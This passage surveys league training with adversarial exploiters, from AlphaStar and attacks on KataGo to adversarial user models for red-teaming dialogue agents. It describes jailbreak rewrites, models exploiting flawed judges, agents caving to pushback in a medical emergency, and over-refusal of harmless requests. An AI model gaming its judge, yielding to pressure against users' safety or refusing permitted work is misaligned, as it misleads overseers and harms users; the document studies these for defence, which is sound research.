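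An adaptive version of the exploiter avoided this. It continues from a past exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent and that no later exploiter has built on. If no such exploiter exists, it returns to its original starting policy. The final league had one main agent and eight adaptive exploiters with different starting policies or opponents.

After 57 days, this league's main agents won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players, although, unlike AlphaStar, they did not have to move a camera. The exploiters were only part of the reason for this result. In week-long ablations, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units and produced more robust main agents, but made the league as a whole only slightly stronger. Another substantial gain came from a KL penalty that kept each agent close to its previous version.

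The narrowing in the small copy does not seem to be purely a matter of scale. AlphaStar trained in a far larger league, but when the team examined its public games, they found that its Zerg agent had built just four types of unit in all its matches against other Zerg players.

### Giving exploiters a goal

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent team, rebuilt AlphaStar's league and also found that the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that searching the whole range of strategies from the human-imitation policy had become too hard.

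ROA-Star therefore gives many exploiters a fixed strategy, specified by AlphaStar's summary z, until the next reset. Some start from a copy of the current main agent and get a strategy with which the main agent often wins, to look for flaws in how it carries out familiar plans. Others start from the human-imitation policy and get a strategy that the main agent executes badly, to search for whole plans that the main agent has never learned to face.

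The second assignment needed a new reward because, under AlphaStar's reward for following z, an exploiter could score well by building the common units on the list and skipping the few that made the strategy work. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded the exploiter for each correct item only until its first mistake.

After five days of training, the team compared the versions by each main agent's lowest win rate against the other versions' main agents. This was 6% for the AlphaStar copy, 12% when exploiters received random strategies, and 21% with the two types of goal-directed exploiter. The team had also trained agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewarded them for scouting. The rate was 19% with only these two additions and 50% with all the changes combined.

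After ten days, they tested both main agents against every model from both leagues:

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate against any one opponent | 1% | 44% |

The AlphaStar copy did respectably on average but almost never beat one of its opponents. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, because each main agent had trained against its own league's exploiters but not the other's, and ROA-Star's exploiters were better. No one trained a new exploiter against the finished agent.

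Vinyals and colleagues took the declining success of AlphaStar's exploiters as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. But ROA-Star's main agent was stronger than the AlphaStar copy's, and its exploiters still remained evenly matched with it. Some of the decline in the original league may therefore have come from exploiters searching poorly for weaknesses. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar in its public games with uncommon strategies such as an early cannon attack. One of AlphaStar's validation agents had used this kind of attack.

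ROA-Star also played the same opponents repeatedly, which AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games had avoided. Three professionals each played it 20 times and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12, 10 and 10 games against them, and its win rate fell as they learned its habits. Huang and colleagues regard a final win rate of at least 50% as evidence of robustness, since nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. However, the win rate might have fallen further if they had played more games.

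### Making exploiters cheaper to train

An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses gets very little information from each game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), at McGill University and the games company Ubisoft, proposed in *Minimax Exploiter* to use the main agent's own estimate of how well it is doing. Their exploiter receives

reward = R − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where R is the ordinary reward and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a in the next situation, s′. The maximum is over all its available actions. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and α sets how much the estimate counts. The exploiter thus earns more for moves that leave the main agent in a position it rates poorly. Bairamian and colleagues shift the extra term so that it is never positive, since an exploiter might otherwise prolong the game to collect it.

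The method was tested in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with one machine running the game and two GPUs for training. Training used no league exploiters and no human data. An exploiter counted as finished when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 finished exploiters, while ordinary exploiter training produced 13. The best main agent trained with the new method won 80% of 1,000 duels against the best main agent from the ordinary league. It won 66% and 70% against agents whose exploiters had hand-designed rewards.

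The saving is useful but modest, and the tests compared main agents only with one another. The method also depends on the main agent's evaluation of positions, which may be wrong where the agent has a blind spot. If the main agent wrongly rates a position as safe, the exploiter gets no bonus for reaching it, even when the exploiter is about to win. In the simple game Connect 4, an exploiter that relied almost entirely on an imperfect opponent's evaluation failed to learn, which is why α has to be small.

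### Beating superhuman Go programs

The strongest evidence that an agent shouldn't be trusted just because it beats its known exploiters comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as AlphaStar trained a main exploiter, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

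KataGo gets stronger the more positions it examines before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo did no search. It still won 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it.

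This attack shows only that self-play can leave a major weakness, since KataGo had never trained against exploiters. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether training could remove it. They tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence, which started 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision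 transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Earlier adversaries' win rate after the defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defended program examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 4,096 |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same version, new "gift" attack | – | 91% | 512 |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | – | 56% | 65,536 |
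| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | A few percent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | A few percent | 81% | 512 |
| Same adversary, more search by the defender | A few percent | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 positions) | 78% | 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues also report win rates of 92% against the first defence and 90% against the second, presumably when the defended program searched less. Still, after nine rounds, the separately trained adversary almost never beat a program that examined 4,096 positions, whereas the original adversary had nearly always beaten an undefended KataGo with the same amount of search. But no defence stopped every new adversary, and most of the successful attacks were further versions of the ring.

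The nine-round experiment is the closest to a league. Its final program had learned to handle the versions of the ring it had met but did not generalize to others, though a person sees little difference between them and can defend against them equally well. Forgetting does not explain this failure, because the program beat all eight earlier adversaries and its training data still included games from every previous round. Playing more games against old opponents, as PFSP does to counter forgetting, would probably have helped little.

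KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. KataGo probably has a great many separate flaws in handling ring-shaped groups, because these groups are rare in self-play and vary in size, in what they surround and in many other ways. An adversary finds one or two of these flaws, more or less by chance, and its training then gives it no incentive to find the rest.

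This account is a reason to train many exploiters from different starting points. The nine-round experiment used one adversary at a time, each continuing from the last. The "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, came from an adversary that started from an early checkpoint, before the original adversary had learned the ring attack. AlphaStar's resets served the same purpose. Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and other population methods as possible remedies but did not test any. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

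In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the original attack's measured success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested it on 24 existing games by the original adversary and did not train a new adversary. KataGo's December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary in a comparable test, but a new adversary then beat it in most games.

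### What would weaken the lesson for dialogue

An agent that beats every exploiter trained so far may still lose to the next one. This is also true outside Go. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 versions of an attack, each trained with different settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. A fixed set of attackers can therefore make a new defence look better than it is, because nobody has adjusted the attack to it.

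Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be an easy case. Go programs are far better than any human, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and making a program robust requires no trade-off in principle. Dialogue agents have none of these advantages. A user can write almost anything, and an agent that becomes more cautious may start refusing harmless requests.

Dialogue agents might still do better. Language models learn from a huge range of text, and an agent trained on several versions of a manipulative request might recognise what they have in common, which KataGo failed to do with its rings. Attackers outside the company may also have fewer resources. The separately trained adversary needed about 500 GPU-days of practice against a frozen program to win 60% of games when that program examined 256 positions. A company can limit how often someone queries its agent, and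 can update the agent during an attack. This protection is incomplete, because a human expert could reproduce several of the Go adversaries' attacks by hand once the adversaries had found them.

The most direct test would be to train a dialogue agent in a league, freeze it, and train many new user models against it from different starting points, each with a stated budget. If nearly all of them found no valid failures, and the agent remained useful to ordinary users, the Go results would be a much weaker warning for dialogue.

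## Defining a win for the agent and for the user model

A game of StarCraft has a clear winner, but a conversation does not. Anyone who builds a league for a dialogue agent therefore has to define winning, and training will exploit whatever is wrong with the definition. The builder has to decide several things before training starts:

- which behaviour counts as a failure, such as breaking a written rule, giving a wrong answer or refusing a harmless request;
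- who or what decides that a failure occurred, and from what evidence;
- what the user model may do to cause a failure;
- what the agent earns for being useful;
- what the user model earns, and whether this is simply the opposite of what the agent earns.

These decisions also affect which opponents the league chooses. PFSP selects opponents by win rate, which requires a single result for each conversation. Suppose one user model makes the agent break rules and another makes it refuse harmless requests. If only broken rules count as losses, the agent will appear to beat the second user model every time, and PFSP will stop selecting it.

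### Different roles, partly shared interests

In StarCraft, one player wins only if the other loses. A conversation between a user and a dialogue agent is not zero-sum in this way. A customer who asks an airline's agent about a refund may want something different from what the airline wants, but a correct answer serves both better than a garbled one. The user also knows what it wants, while the agent has to work that out from the conversation. Only the agent will be released, so it has to be useful to the public, while a user model has to be useful only to the developers.

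Developers choose what an adversarial user model is rewarded for, so they could make the game zero-sum by rewarding it with exactly what the agent loses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. They proved that at a Nash equilibrium, the reward model scores the defender's response to any request at or above zero, their threshold for safety.

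If some request got a negative score, the attacker could send only that request and push the average below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, since a plain refusal scores exactly zero, so its strategy was not a best response. The result depends on the reward model being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, which is hard in practice. It is also a weak guarantee, since an agent that refuses everything satisfies it.

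### Why the agent needs a second score

In this invented example, three agents each receive 40 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. One scoring method subtracts a point for every harmful request the agent carries out. The other also adds a point for every harmless request the agent answers.

| Agent | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests answered | Score for violations only | Score including helpfulness |
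|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Considers each request | 4 | 55 | −4 | 51 |
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | −40 | 20 |

If only violations count, the agent that refuses everything wins, but it comes last when helpfulness is scored too. The ranking also depends on w, the number of points each harmless answer earns. The agent that considers each request scores 55w − 4. It beats the agent that refuses everything when w is above about 0.07, but loses to the one that answers everything when w is above 7.2.

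The second score works only if the agent receives some harmless requests. If every request is harmful, no agent can earn points for helpfulness, and refusing everything is again the best strategy. Self-RedTeam therefore starts half of its attacks from harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. If the defender refuses one, it loses points and the attacker gains them. *MAGIC* (2026), a similar attacker-defender system, has a separate refusal reward for the same reason.

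Some published defences behave almost like the agent in the top row. Liu and colleagues tested a Llama model trained with latent adversarial training, which makes a model resist disturbances to its internal activations. It refused nearly all harmful requests, but the share of harmless ones it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), however, another Llama model trained this way answered 62% of the harmless requests on the same benchmark. The paper also tested a different defence, which let through almost no attacks but answered only 11.2% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks.

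### Judges and their errors

The judge can be a program, a language model with a written rubric, a trained classifier or a person. A program comes closest to StarCraft's automatic result. In the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent talks to a simulated user and can change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, and persuasive wording cannot affect the comparison.

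Such a check can still give the wrong result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes. The answer key can be wrong too. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a later version corrected. A user model trained on such tasks could earn a reward when the agent behaves correctly.

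A rubric can cover far more kinds of behaviour than a program, but it leaves more room for interpretation. For example, a rule against medical advice does not settle whether an agent may explain what a common drug does. People agreed only moderately about when Sparrow had broken a rule. A user model rewarded for every reported violation would probably concentrate on borderline questions, which are easier to win than clear ones. The agent might then learn to avoid the whole subject.

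Trained classifiers use so little compute that developers can run them on every training conversation. Self-RedTeam's classifier labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. Developers still have to choose which labels count as harmful. *MAGIC*, for instance, counts a response as harmful even if its classifier labels it only "controversial". Developers check the other judges against human judgments, but people are too slow to score a whole training run, so they usually score a sample.

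*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that respond to speech, includes a check of this kind on 500 responses. The automatic judge labeled 226 of them unsafe, but people considered 43 of those safe. It missed only 3 of the 186 that people considered unsafe. A developer who wants a cautious estimate of risk might accept such a judge. But a user model in training would get easy wins from false alarms like these 43.

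*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses to several kinds of attack, then tested four automatic judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The four judges would presumably do better on ordinary conversations, because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded easy cases such as most plain refusals. But accuracy on flagged responses is what matters in a league, because those responses earn a user model its reward.

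Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of conversations and that the agent never fails. A user model with 100 independent attempts at each test case would still appear to succeed in 63% of cases. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on many attempts. It had the lowest rate once the researchers multiplied each figure by the judge's precision, the share of reported failures that people confirm. Counting a success only after the judge flagged several responses to the same request made the results more reliable. Adding judges helped less, because on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimously wrong.

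Training a model against a judge's verdicts can turn an occasional error into a habit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes models trained to solve maths problems with a language-model judge as their only source of reward. The researchers deliberately made one judge accept any answer that lacked the usual box. A model began to exploit this flaw at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run, where the researchers had not seeded the model with unboxed answers, it produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. If user models behave similarly, a flaw in the judge does little harm until one of them finds it by chance. A league makes that more likely because its many user models start from different places.

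### What counts as a valid attempt

A user model can also win by straying from its task, even when the judge reads the agent's reply correctly. If the task is to get help with something harmful, the user model can rewrite the request until it is harmless, then collect a reward because the agent did not refuse. *CHASE* (2026) calls this intent drift. When Self-RedTeam trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, the share of its rewrites that kept the original intent fell to about 60%. An attempt that loses the original intent should therefore earn nothing, however the agent responds. Otherwise the user model learns to make more such attempts, and the agent trains on replies wrongly counted as failures.

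Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, set out unusually detailed rules. Their system, StressSim, simulates customers who are difficult but not malicious. In a valid conversation, the user supplies all the information that the agent needs for the task. The user must also sound natural, stay consistent, move the conversation forward, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue the assigned goal. A language model judges all of this. StressSim then searches for instructions to the simulated user that maximize

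R = −(share of subtasks the agent completes) − β(1 − C),

where C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. Sharma and colleagues set β to 5. A valid conversation then scores at least −1 and an invalid one at most −5, so no invalid conversation can outscore a valid one. If β were 0.5, a user who made the task impossible by withholding a booking number would score −0.5, which is better than the −1 for an honest user whom the agent served perfectly.

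Simulated users that kept within these limits still made the agent fail more often. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the estimated chance that an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would complete a task four times out of four fell from 32% with ordinary simulated users to 10% with StressSim's. The judge found all the StressSim conversations valid at the first attempt. But the search does not always find the hardest valid user. On MultiWOZ, another set of customer-service tasks, StressSim reduced the same agent's estimated chance from 92% to 62%, while a hand-written user built around unavailable services reduced it to 16%, with 98% of conversations valid at the first attempt.

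A user model can also exploit the validity judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes user models rewarded when a discriminator, a network trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones, classified their conversations as real. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the user models could end up less natural than without this reward. Retraining the discriminator as the user models changed prevented this.

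### AdvGame's swapped objectives

Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame as an alternative to the zero-sum approach of Self-RedTeam. An attacker receives a request labelled harmful or harmless and rewrites it without changing its substance. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies once. Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the two roles because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not safe to release as the defender.

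If ρ is the attacker's policy, π the defender's, x the rewritten request and y the reply, each model maximizes the expected value of its own objective:

- attacker: R_att − β log[ρ(x)/ρ₀(x)];
- defender: R_def − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

ρ₀ and π₀ are the starting models, and the second term in each line is the usual KL penalty. The game would be zero-sum, apart from these penalties, if R_att were equal to −R_def. Paulus and colleagues instead swapped the two goals, depending on the original request.

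| Original request | What the defender aims for | What the attacker aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A direct and helpful answer | A deflection |
| Harmful | A deflection | A direct and helpful answer |

A deflection engages with the user and offers safe, related information without giving what the user asked for. Under the judge's rubric, a good deflection scores higher than a flat refusal, so an agent that refuses everything does not get the best score even on harmful requests.

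The swap matters when the defender produces gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. The attacker would win by causing gibberish in a zero-sum game, but gains nothing from it in AdvGame, where it needs a coherent reply of the wrong kind. To get one, it has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse, which are the mistakes the developers want to find.

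Training proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the same request.
2. A judge checks whether each version is faithful to the original. A faithful version always beats an unfaithful one, and if neither is faithful, the system discards both.
3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful version, and the judge picks the better reply by the defender's standard.
4. If both versions are faithful, the judge compares the winning replies by the attacker's standard to decide which version was the better attack.
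5. Both models become more likely to produce their winning texts and less likely to produce their losing ones.

The judge compares texts in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at scoring one reliably. The texts come from a running average of each model's recent weights, instead of its latest version, to keep training stable.

The table gives results for the models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of harmful prompts, and WildJailbreak also has harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

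| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
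| General helpfulness (ArenaHard score) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

The Qwen model became much safer with little downside. The Llama model stopped answering nearly a third of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious, and it improved only slightly on DAN. Paulus and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to a weak attacker, which rarely wrote harmless requests that were hard to recognise as harmless, so the defender got little practice with them. Another version of AdvGame, in which the judge scored each reply separately, shows why both attack success and answers to harmless prompts need to be measured. With Llama, it had the lowest attack success rates, including 0.3% on DAN, but answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts.

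The table's prompts were fixed in advance, but Paulus and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that search for a prompt that works against the particular model. One attack's success rate against the Qwen model fell from 45% to 7%, and another's fell from 49% to 10%. The third, which can produce unreadable text, still succeeded 25% of the time, about as often as it did against Self-RedTeam.

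It is hard to tell how much the swapped objectives contributed, since AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its separate models, paired comparisons and averaged weights. Paulus and colleagues do not report a run that changes only the payoffs. The version of AdvGame with separate scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam. With Qwen, that version's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.3%, roughly midway between Self-RedTeam's and the main version's, but on HarmBench it was only slightly better than Self-RedTeam's.

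Their other ablations with Qwen suggest that the judge mattered more than the attacker's training. Keeping the attacker fixed raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%, while asking the judge for separate scores instead of comparisons raised it to 30.8%. Training with separate scores produced higher rewards but a less safe model. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models may have been exploiting its weaknesses.

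### MASP and rational resistance

AdvGame's attacker wins or loses on a single reply. In longer conversations, a user can be difficult simply by not giving in. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to persuade a user to do something, such as donate to a charity. Its system, MASP, alternates between training the agent and training the user model, and rewards the user model's resistance only when it is reasonable.

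MASP represents the user's state of mind, z, by short descriptions of what the user believes, wants and intends, along with numbers for receptivity, confidence and mood. A frozen network estimates z after each exchange. For the charity task, the target state z* is a user who trusts the charity and intends to donate now. Progress towards it is

s = (z − z₀)·(z* − z₀) / |z* − z₀|²,

where z₀ is the user's state at the start. (The full formula also weights the components.) Progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the target, and Δs is the change in one exchange. The user model's reward for that exchange is

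r_U = −w_prog Δs + w_rat q.

The first term penalizes the user model for moving towards the agent's goal. In the second, q is 1 if a language-model judge rates the user's reply as rational, −1 if it does not, and 0 if it gives no usable verdict. A reply is rational if the user changes their mind when given a concrete and honest reason, or reasonably holds out when there is none. The terms' weights, w_prog and w_rat, were 1 and 0.5 in the charity task. The agent earns w_prog Δs, minus a penalty for misjudging the user's state of mind, which it has to infer from the conversation. The two sides therefore have opposite rewards for progress, but the user model's reward for being rational does not reduce the agent's reward.

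The next table shows the user model's reward with these weights, using an invented value of 0.2 for the progress made when the user partly concedes.

| What the agent offered | User gives some ground | User does not move |
|---|---|---|
| A good reason | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Only pressure | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0.5 |

The user model's best policy is to yield to good reasons and resist pressure. A rational reply earns it one point more than an irrational one, which is as much as it would lose by moving all the way from its starting point to the target. Without this reward for rationality, its best policy would be to reject everything, which would make it both unrealistic and a poor opponent. MASP's training method compares the agent's attempts with one another and reinforces the better ones. If the user model always refuses or always agrees, a good argument makes no more progress than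 a bad one, so the agent cannot learn which to use. AlphaStar's exploiters had the same difficulty learning against main agents they could never beat.

Liu and colleagues tested MASP on 99 charity conversations of up to eight exchanges, using Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They compared it with an agent that had only learned to imitate human dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and with a planner-only agent, which had the same hand-written planning aids as MASP but had not trained against an adversarial user. These are the results against the harder of two simulated users:

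| Agent | Success | Success with a consistently rational user | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASP | 78.8% | 56.6% | 4.56 |
| Planner-only | 61.6% | 38.4% | 5.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 45.5% | 6.23 |

The middle column excludes successes in which the judge considered too many of the user's replies irrational. On that measure, MASP's lead over supervised fine-tuning is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 24, so it could be due to chance. The planning aids also account for much of the result, since without them MASP's success rate fell to 62.6%, only five points above supervised fine-tuning. The harder user came from MASP's training, which gave MASP an advantage over agents that had never faced it. But across three different simulated users, MASP's lowest success rate was still 73.7%, compared with 61.6% for planner-only and 54.5% for supervised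 fine-tuning.

MASP gained less in some other tasks. In emotional support, it succeeded in every conversation with the harder user, but planner-only had already reached 98%. In price negotiation, with a smaller model and the easier seller, MASP and supervised fine-tuning scored almost the same, at 72.8% and 72.6%. When only deals with a rational seller were counted, MASP did worse, at 3.0% against 5.7%.

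Oddly, in the negotiation task, the seller trained by self-play accepted deals that favoured the buyer more often than the seller that only imitated people. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the trained seller as the easier one. They set w_rat to zero in every task except the charity one, so results from the other tasks are not evidence for rewarding rational resistance.

Human checkers agreed with the rationality judge on 91.8% of 425 replies in the charity task, so its verdicts there were probably sound. But every user in these experiments was simulated, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not establish how MASP would perform with real people.

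## Which user models to train and what each can reveal

Once developers can decide who won a conversation, they have to choose which user models to train and which versions of the dialogue agent to train them against. AlphaStar's roles help with choosing the versions. The best guide to choosing the user models is a growing number of tests with simulated users, nearly all run outside any league.

### AlphaStar's roles in dialogue

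| Role in AlphaStar's league | Counterpart in dialogue | Opponents in training | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The dialogue agent | Current and frozen user models | – |
| Main exploiter | A user model aimed at the current agent | The current agent only | The agent's newest flaws, including any that the latest training introduced |
| League exploiter | A user model aimed at every version | All saved versions of the agent | Failures that the versions share |
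| Frozen exploiter | A frozen past user model | None, since it no longer learns | Old failures that have come back |

Frozen user models serve as regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. Suppose a user model once talked an airline's agent into promising a refund that the airline's rules forbid. Developers can run the same user model against every later version of the agent. Replaying its saved messages would be a poorer test, because they stop making sense once the new agent replies differently.

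League exploiters carry over imperfectly from AlphaStar to dialogue. Every agent in AlphaStar's league played the same game, so league exploiters could also train against other exploiters. In dialogue, user models have nothing to test in each other, so a league exploiter would face only saved versions of one agent. These versions probably share many flaws, because each developed from the one before. The public will use only the newest version, so finding a failure that only older versions show is of little use. Developers could therefore reward the user model only when the versions it defeats include the newest.

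AlphaStar's exploiters aimed to win more than 70% of their games, but a user model that obtains dangerous medical advice in only 5% of conversations has found a serious problem. PFSP using f_hard with p = 2 would give that user model a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with 0.64 for one that causes a trivial lapse 80% of the time. A dialogue league would therefore have to weight failures by severity as well as frequency.

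AlphaStar's exploiters began by imitating people, whereas developers usually make a user model by prompting an assistant, which has learned to be agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that models are more sycophantic than the real users they talk to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. An assistant may also refuse to play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a persuasion exercise in which Claude Opus 5 was asked to play someone with an opinion on a topic such as access to anti-ageing therapies, and it refused on all 672 turns.

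### The first large test of one language model by another

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher to write the questions as well. They compared four ways of producing questions:

1. Prompt the model for a list of questions, with no examples.
2. Add some of those questions to the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies.
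3. Train the model further on the questions that had worked.
4. Continue from there with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that drew offensive replies.

Adding examples raised the success rate without much loss of variety. Further training on successful questions worked about as well but produced less variety, and reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty narrowed the range of questions, as already described. The simplest method alone exposed several kinds of failure.

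| Failure | How the team detected it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | A trained classifier | 18,444 replies to 500,000 questions |
| Repeating training data | 13 consecutive words matching a training text | 1,709 replies to the same questions |
| Giving out phone numbers | A program that recognises their format | 3,206 replies to 100,000 questions; 479 of the 2,790 different numbers were in the training data |
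| Bias against groups | The classifier, on questions that differed only in the group they named | Large differences between groups |
| Offence in longer conversations | The classifier, over as many as 16 turns | More offensive replies as adversarial conversations went on |

Some of the phone numbers belonged to real helplines, which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. The model's questions also drew out offensive language that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, 37 never appeared in an existing set of conversations by paid human adversaries.

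The chatbot stayed the same during these experiments. Perez and colleagues suggested training it jointly with the user model, so that each failure found would lead to a repair and then a new search. A league is one way to organise this joint training.

### Broken rules and giving way to pressure

Suppose a user asks a bank's agent how index funds work, mentions an inheritance a few messages later, and finally asks which of two funds the agent would pick. An agent with a rule against financial advice would break it by picking one. It should explain the difference and decline to choose. The best evidence for training a separate user model for each rule is still the Sparrow team's experiment with human participants.

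Pushback is harder to judge, because sometimes the user is right. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that organisations in India, South Africa and Kenya run on WhatsApp. Local experts had checked the simulated users' habits against real conversations. These users sometimes played down a symptom without adding any medical information. In one case, a child with an ear infection had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. The agent recognised the emergency, but when the mother objected that it was late at night, it agreed that the clinic visit could wait until morning. The failure occurred with both a medically trained model and general-purpose ones. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulator, so they have an interest in showing that it finds failures, but the cases they describe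 are plainly dangerous.

How often agents give way varies widely. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers to medical questions in 6.99% of multi-turn trials and 2.53% of single-turn ones. Across five models, the multi-turn rate ranged from 0.4% to 14.1%.

A user model that earned a reward whenever the agent changed its mind would teach the agent to be stubborn. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer without giving a reason. If a is the share of first answers that were right, k the share of right answers the model abandoned and c the share of wrong answers it corrected, the challenge changes accuracy by

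Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B got 66.0% of its first answers right. With up to 1,024 tokens to reply to the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. An agent that never changed its answers would have missed that gain. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and accuracy fell slightly, so a league that shortened replies to save computing power would misjudge how the agent responds to pushback.

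Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B firmer by altering its internal activations. In a version of the test without reasoning, this cut abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may better separate abandoning answers from correcting them. Still, the user model's reward should depend on whether the agent's first answer was right, or on whether the user gave a good reason, as in MASP.

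### StressSim's difficult but honest users

An agent can also fail a user who is not trying to get anything improper. Sharma and colleagues built StressSim to find such failures under the validity rules described earlier. Its simulated user has three parts, each of them a prompted language model:

- a tracker splits the user's goal into smaller goals and records progress on each;
- a planner decides what the user does next, including what information to give, what tone to take and whether to make a mistake;
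- a generator sees only the plan and writes the message.

StressSim searches for better instructions to the planner, separately for each task, without changing the models' weights. It tries several candidates in conversation with the agent and keeps the valid ones that caused the most failures. A language model then rewrites these based on what went wrong, and the cycle repeats. The whole search takes four rounds and 20 trial conversations per task.

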